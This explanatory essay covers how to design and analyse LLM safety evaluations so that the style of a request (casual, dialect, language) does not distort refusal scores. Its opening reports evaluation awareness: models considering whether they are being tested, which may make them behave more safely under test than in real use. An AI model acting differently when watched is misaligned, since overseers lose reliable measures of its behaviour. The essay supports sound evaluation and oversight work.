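Some frontier models now routinely consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

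A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, let alone acting on that conclusion. The 96% should also be compared with the rate in ordinary use, just as a refusal rate on harmful requests should be compared with the rate on harmless ones. A model that wondered about tests in 90% of real conversations would be poor at telling tests from real use. The test also can't show much about how the thought affects behavior, because only about eight runs in 200 would lack it.

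Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring influence on behavior. According to cheema, a judge model scored each transcript for signs that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, so a reader cannot tell whether the model's safety scores are too high, too low or about right.

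This uncertainty has already affected decisions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

### Why agreement between styles is not enough

Suppose that a model's score on a set of requests is the sum of a baseline *μ*, an effect *α* of the style in which the requests are written, and an effect *β* of looking like a test:

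score = *μ* + *α*ₛ + *βT*

Here *s* is the style, and *T* is 1 for prompts that look like a test and 0 for prompts that do not. When an evaluator compares formal and casual versions of a prompt that both look like tests, *β* cancels, however large it is, and the difference between the scores is *α*(formal) − *α*(casual).

For example, a model might refuse 95% of harmful requests in formal English, 94% in casual English and 95% in Singaporean English. If looking like a test raises each rate by 8 percentage points, the rates in ordinary use would be 87%, 86% and 87%. The evaluator would correctly conclude that these styles make almost no difference, but would overestimate every refusal rate by 8 points. Comparing the styles cannot reveal this error because it is the same in all three.

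A gap between styles can also be misleading. A casual rewrite with abbreviations and no answer options may look less like a test than the original, and part of *β* will then look like an effect of casual English. Rewriting only the tone probably reduces this risk, judging by Devbunova's result for academic English, though that result came from one probe in one small model.

To estimate *β*, an evaluator needs some prompts that do not look like tests, such as requests sampled from real users. Removing the visible signs of a test may not be enough. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether a model was under its developer's oversight, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at telling test-like questions from deployment-like ones fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But a probe of models' internal states could still rank a pair of the reworded questions correctly at least 98% of the time, perhaps by using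 content that the rewording preserved.

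## How should an evaluation be designed so that style does not distort it?

An evaluator has to plan for style before collecting any responses. If the test has no harmless requests, or nobody checked whether the rewrites kept their meaning, no later analysis can make up for it. A sound design has eight steps:

1. State the construct, and decide what style may change in a response.
2. Sample real users' messages to find out which styles matter.
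3. Have speakers write the parallel forms, and have other people check them.
4. Give each model harmful and harmless requests in every style, and run the reference form twice.
5. Have people check a sample of the grader's labels in each style.
6. Estimate how much of the variation comes from items, styles and models.
7. Examine the items that work differently in different styles.
8. Test whether the effect of style is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

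### Deciding what style may change

Sometimes a good model should respond differently to a different style. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask. Each question was given in three conditions: with no sign of the writer's age, with wording or context that suggested a child, and with an instruction stating the age. A judge model rated each response from 1 to 5 for how well it suited a child. The average rose by 0.89 points when the prompt suggested a child and by 1.67 when the instruction stated the age. An evaluator who expected identical responses would have counted this improvement as a fault.

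The prompts that suggested a child also added content, such as a story about a school friend, so the study does not isolate childish spelling or grammar. Those may be poor clues anyway. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell which answer came from a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Claude Fable 5 identified the 17-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 trials, and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. This was only one text, but it shows how differently models can interpret the same writing. If age should affect the response, the test needs a version that states the writer's age, like the one Arif and colleagues included. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether a model failed to infer that the writer was a child or inferred it and responded badly.

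Professional vocabulary raises a similar problem. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short answers without jargon, while experts expect dense answers that skip the basics. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that adapts its answers to a user's expertise, partly based on vocabulary. If a nurse and a patient ask about the dose of a drug, a model may therefore explain the answer differently to each, but it should give them the same dose.

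Harmful requests are harder to evaluate, because a developer might want a model to tell professionals more than it tells the public. Anyone can imitate professional vocabulary, so whether it should change the model's response is a policy decision that the evaluator should not leave to the grader. For every item, the evaluator should write down what must stay the same across styles and what may change.

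### Finding out how people write

*RealSWE* is a good example of how to sample styles. It took the first request from each of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, then removed conversation, pasted model output and other text that wasn't a request for work. Of the 718 requests left, about 87% were casual and about half contained a command. *RealSWE* then rewrote benchmark tasks in the most common style.

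To vary style and information separately, it also sorted each task description into parts, such as the problem, the desired behavior and the steps to reproduce a bug, before changing the style. Realistic requests lowered the solve rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models, but style alone had only small effects, which differed between models. For bug fixes, stating the desired behavior raised the solve rate by about 8 points.

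Evaluators without their own logs can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026). Its users reached ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, so the dataset probably overrepresents people interested in technology (*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, 2026). The conversations are also more than two years old, and people may write to chatbots differently now.

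The sample should consist of whole messages because features of style occur together. A casual message may also be short and contain typos, and a test that varies one feature at a time could miss their combined effect. People may write harmful requests differently from ordinary ones, so an evaluator who wants to estimate how often a behavior occurs in deployment needs a separate sample of harmful requests.

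### Writing and checking the parallel forms

Each writer should get a list of the facts and conditions that an item must contain, then write the item in their own words. Several people should write in each style, since one person's habits can't represent a whole dialect. Another group should rewrite the items in plain standard English to control for the effects of rewriting.

Other speakers then check the versions without knowing which is the original or how any model responded, because a rater who knows that a model failed an item may look harder for a flaw in it. For questions with a right answer, a different group of people should answer each version, which tests its difficulty directly. Harmful requests have no right answer, so raters can instead judge how clear each request is and how much harm it could do.

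Checking thousands of items by hand takes a lot of work. For *RealSWE*, two people independently judged a sample of 100 rewrites, and a language model that agreed closely with them checked the rest. The researchers removed 22 of 403 candidates. They had already excluded about two thirds of the original tasks for lacking some kind of information, so they compared the 381 remaining tasks with the 848 they had left out. The remaining tasks were no easier and were not concentrated in particular software projects. Any evaluator who removes many items should make the same comparison.

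### Collecting the responses

Every model should get every item in every style, and the items should include both harmful and harmless requests. Without the harmless ones, the evaluator cannot tell whether a model is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just more inclined to refuse.

Models can also respond differently to an identical prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is). A grader labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% did. Some of this variation came from the grader, not the tested model.

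The evaluator should run the reference form twice, or use the plain rewrite for comparison at temperature 0. If 12% of labels differ between formal and casual English, but 9% differ between two runs of the formal version, most of the changes are not due to style.

The number of runs per request should depend on what the evaluator wants to know. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the request's most common label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. That makes sense for claims about particular requests, but for an average score, new items are usually a better use of the budget than repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that asking each MMLU question three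 times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions and, once those ran out, more prompt wordings.

The evaluator should send prompts of different styles in a mixed order. Lin warns that providers can update a model without announcing it. If all the casual prompts came last, an update halfway through the evaluation would look like an effect of style. Recording the model version, date and settings makes such a problem easier to find.

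### Separating the sources of variation

With several models and styles, the evaluator can fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in labels:

*y* = *μ* + *M*ₘ + *S*ₛ + *I*ᵢ + (*IS*)ᵢₛ + (*MS*)ₘₛ + *ε*

*y* is 1 if model *m* refuses item *i* in style *s* and 0 otherwise, *μ* is the overall refusal rate, and *M*ₘ is how far model *m*'s rate is from *μ*. The remaining term, *ε*, covers differences between runs and anything else the equation leaves out. Harmful and harmless requests need separate analyses.

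| Term | What a large variance means |
|---|---|
| Item, *I* | Models refuse some requests much more often than others in every style, so the test needs many items. |
| Style, *S* | Style shifts refusals in the same direction for most models and items. |
| Item by style, *IS* | Style affects some items much more than others, because of faulty rewrites or real weaknesses. |
| Model by style, *MS* | Style affects models differently, so their ranking may depend on it. |

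When refusal rates are close to 0% or 100%, a logistic version of this regression is safer. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, recommends statistical models of this kind and applies them to results from 22 frontier language models. It also distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because a different set of questions could have given a different score.

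The same distinction applies to style. Suppose the effect of casual English has a standard deviation of 35 points between items, and the average effect has a standard deviation of 2 points between writers. With 440 items from one writer, the standard error of the estimated effect of casual English in general is √(35²/440 + 2²) = 2.6 points. Ten times as many items from the same writer would reduce it only to 2.1. Dividing the original 440 items among four writers would reduce it to 1.9, at almost no extra cost.

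*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in a score computed from their internal states. The score's reliability coefficient, where 1 is perfect, would have reached only 0.021 with an unlimited number of items, but 0.541 with an unlimited number of different texts wrapped around them.

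The model-by-style variance is hard to estimate from a few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar reliability coefficient of 0.251 for safety scores from five models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. An evaluator with so few models should instead report the effect of each style on each model.

It also helps to compare the variance from style with the variance the test is supposed to measure. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, answer personality questionnaires as five imagined people. They used five versions each of the person's description, the instructions, the question and the option labels. On many questions, these changes in presentation together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of person did. The result depends partly on which people the researchers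 chose, since people who differed more from one another would have produced more variation. In a refusal test, the corresponding comparison is between the effect of style and the effect of whether the request is harmful or harmless.

A small pilot study can show where more data would help. Messing reanalyzed responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark, using three graders and several wordings of their instructions. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and wording alone for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as much grading as one grader with one wording. Using five wordings and eight repetitions required 120 times as much grading as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%. Because the study varied the wording of the graders' instructions, it does not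 show that users' style is unimportant.

### Drop, rewrite or keep?

An analysis of differential item functioning (DIF), with suitable anchors, picks out the items on which style has an unusual effect. The evaluator then has three choices:

| Choice | When it is appropriate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | It has a fault that nobody can repair. | The test may no longer cover part of the construct. |
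| Rewrite it | The new version changed the meaning or difficulty. | The rewrite may introduce a new fault, so people must check it and the models must answer it again. |
| Keep it and report the effect | Speakers find the versions equivalent, and the grader is right. | The scores differ between styles, but this is a real result. |

Messing planned five versions of the MMLU prompt but had to drop one. Because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Without that version, the wording of the prompt explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised this to 70%. Dropping the version was justified, because the models might well have answered correctly if their responses had not been cut off.

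Dropping even a few valid items can hide a real weakness. Suppose a model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests in formal English and 178 in casual English. The DIF analysis flags 15 requests, and the model refused all 15 in formal English but only 3 in casual English. Without those 15, the gap disappears, because the model refuses 175 of the other 185 requests (94.6%) in each style.

Raters should therefore decide whether an item is faulty before they see how the models responded to it. The evaluator should also publish scores with and without the dropped items, so readers can see how much dropping them changed the results.

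### Why a non-significant difference is not invariance

Suppose a model receives 440 harmful requests, each written in both formal and casual English, and refuses only one of the two versions for 53 of them (12%). It refuses only the formal version of 30 requests and only the casual version of 23, so its refusal rate is 1.6 percentage points lower in casual English. A paired test gives a *p*-value of about 0.41, and many researchers would report that style had no significant effect.

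That result does not show that the styles are equivalent, because its 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 1.1. When a share *p* of labels changes and the average difference is small, the standard error of the difference is about √(*p*/*n*). Here it is √(0.12/440), or 1.65 points, which gives a margin of ±2.7 points around the estimate.

To support a claim of invariance, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and tests whether the true difference is smaller. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out a fall or a rise as large as the margin. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin. If the label changes in 12% of 440 pairs, the interval is too wide for a 2-point margin even when the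 observed difference is zero.

The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing, if style truly has no effect, is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *p*/*m*²,

where *m* is the margin. For a 2-point margin and 12% changed labels, this is 8.56 × 0.12/0.02², or about 2,570 pairs.

| Labels that change | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 480 |
| 12% | 10,280 | 2,570 | 1,140 |
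| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,900 |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a smaller figure of 1,855 pairs for the same margin and rate of change, because its formula uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. When the true difference is zero, chance can push the estimate too far in either direction, so each direction can account for only half of the 20% allowed for failure. The value 0.842 would be right if the test could fail in only one direction. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) makes this correction. With 1,855 pairs, the chance of passing is only about 60%, instead of the intended 80%.

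Singh's figure of 1,855 pairs is correct if the evaluator only wants to rule out a fall of 2 points in refusals and would accept a rise. A single one-sided test is then enough, and that many pairs give it 80% power. This test is reasonable for harmful requests, as long as a separate test covers over-refusal.

These figures assume that style has no effect. If casual English lowers refusals by 1 point, the evaluator needs about 7,400 pairs to show that the effect is below 2 points, because the true effect is closer to the 2-point margin.

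The margin should be based on the decision that the evaluation will inform. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting it before seeing the data and tying it to a practical requirement instead of a round number. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points, and all 12 models that scored high enough to be informative passed. Four of them still showed statistically significant differences between the languages, of up to 4.8 points. Both results are correct, but a customer who cares about a 3-point difference should not treat the two versions as equivalent.

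Even a 2-point margin can be too wide in a safety evaluation. If a model fulfills 2% of harmful requests in formal English and 4% in casual English, the difference is only 2 points, but the model fulfills twice as many in casual English. A margin on the ratio of the two rates would detect this doubling. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which is about medical models, uses ratios between 0.80 and 1.25. The evaluator could instead use a much smaller absolute margin, but a half-point margin could require up to about 13,700 pairs even when the refusal rate is 98% in both styles and at most 4% of labels can change.

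An evaluator who can't run that many can report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different measurement. In the example with 440 requests, that margin is 4.3 points, which is much more informative than "not significant".

Claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. In a larger collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 pairs of models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those pairs the two models got different items right.

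### The joint testing exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, describes a multilingual evaluation that tried out several parts of this design. AI safety institutes and other government-backed bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts per language covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked the translations. Both a grader model and human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

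On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. But English was not always the safest, so an evaluation should not treat its reference form as the ideal. On privacy, the best of the other languages scored about 8 points higher than English for one model and 14 for the other.

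The grader disagreed with people about 18.9% of the responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the gaps between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the grader accepted because of the warning. The participants avoided this problem in their main results by using the human labels.

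Translation caused other problems. Translators had instructions to leave proper names unchanged, but Vij and colleagues later listed English names in translated prompts as a weakness, because they mix two languages in one request. They conclude that literal translation is not enough. One prompt about copyright used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators judged responses in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on Eliot's work had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful. The remedy is to replace the poem in every language with a work still under copyright, so that the versions stay parallel.

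For Cantonese, responses acceptable only in English were about as common as responses acceptable only in Cantonese, so the differences canceled out in the averages. For Telugu, more than three quarters of one model's responses were in English, and many responses counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the request. The participants added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted neither category, and recommend more such labels.

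The exercise was limited by having few annotators for most languages and only one for Telugu. The results came from a single run in each language, although repeated runs in English and Japanese were fairly consistent. Some languages had only part of the test, so comparisons with them must use only the shared prompts. The main scores also combined harmful and benign prompts, which makes it impossible to separate how well a model distinguishes the two from how cautious it is. Still, the participants found problems because people who knew the languages read the responses, and scores alone would have concealed most of those problems.

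### What to publish, and at what cost

The most useful result is a score for each style, with the information a reader needs to interpret it. Here is such a report for an invented model, based on 1,300 harmful requests and as many harmless ones, with a margin of 2 points:

| | Formal | Formal, second run | Casual | Singaporean English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 94.0% | 94.1% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
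| Difference from formal, with 90% interval | | +0.1 (−0.7 to +0.9) | −3.0 (−4.2 to −1.8) | −0.5 (−1.6 to +0.6) |
| Labels changed on harmful requests | | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| Grader's labels that people judged wrong | 3% | 3% | 5% | 3% |

The results for Singaporean English are equivalent to those for formal English at this margin, although more labels changed between these styles than between two runs of the same prompts. Casual English had the worst result on harmful requests, and its interval extends beyond the margin. The model also refused fewer harmless requests in casual English, so it mainly became less cautious. Its *d′* barely changed, from 3.11 to 3.09, while its *c* rose from 0 to 0.21. The grader made more errors on casual responses, so an audit should establish how much of the 3-point fall is real.

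The report should give the average score across styles and identify the style with the worst score. If the evaluator tested many styles, they should retest the worst one on new items, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance.

A comparison of several models should also report their ranking in each style and which pairs change places. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. The published confidence intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the intervals also accounted for differences between the programs that ran the models, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. A ranking based on one style could be just as uncertain.

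Singh recommends releasing the result for every item, which lets other researchers check the analysis. For a safety evaluation, evaluators can publish the labels but share the wordings that weakened refusals only with people who need them to fix the model.

Writing and checking the rewrites would probably take more time than any other step. At five minutes each, rewriting 2,570 harmful and 2,570 harmless requests would take about 430 hours for one style and more than 2,100 hours for five, not counting checks. If the evaluator instead divided the same 5,140 rewrites among five styles, each style would have 514 harmful requests and an interval of about ±2.5 points, assuming 12% of labels change. That is precise enough to detect an 8-point effect, but not to show that an effect is below 2 points.

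The best compromise is probably to test in two stages. A pilot with a few hundred items can screen many styles for large effects, and a full equivalence test can then cover one or two styles that many users write in or that had worrying pilot results. A few well-tested styles are more useful than a long list of inconclusive results, provided the report also names the styles that got only a pilot or no test.
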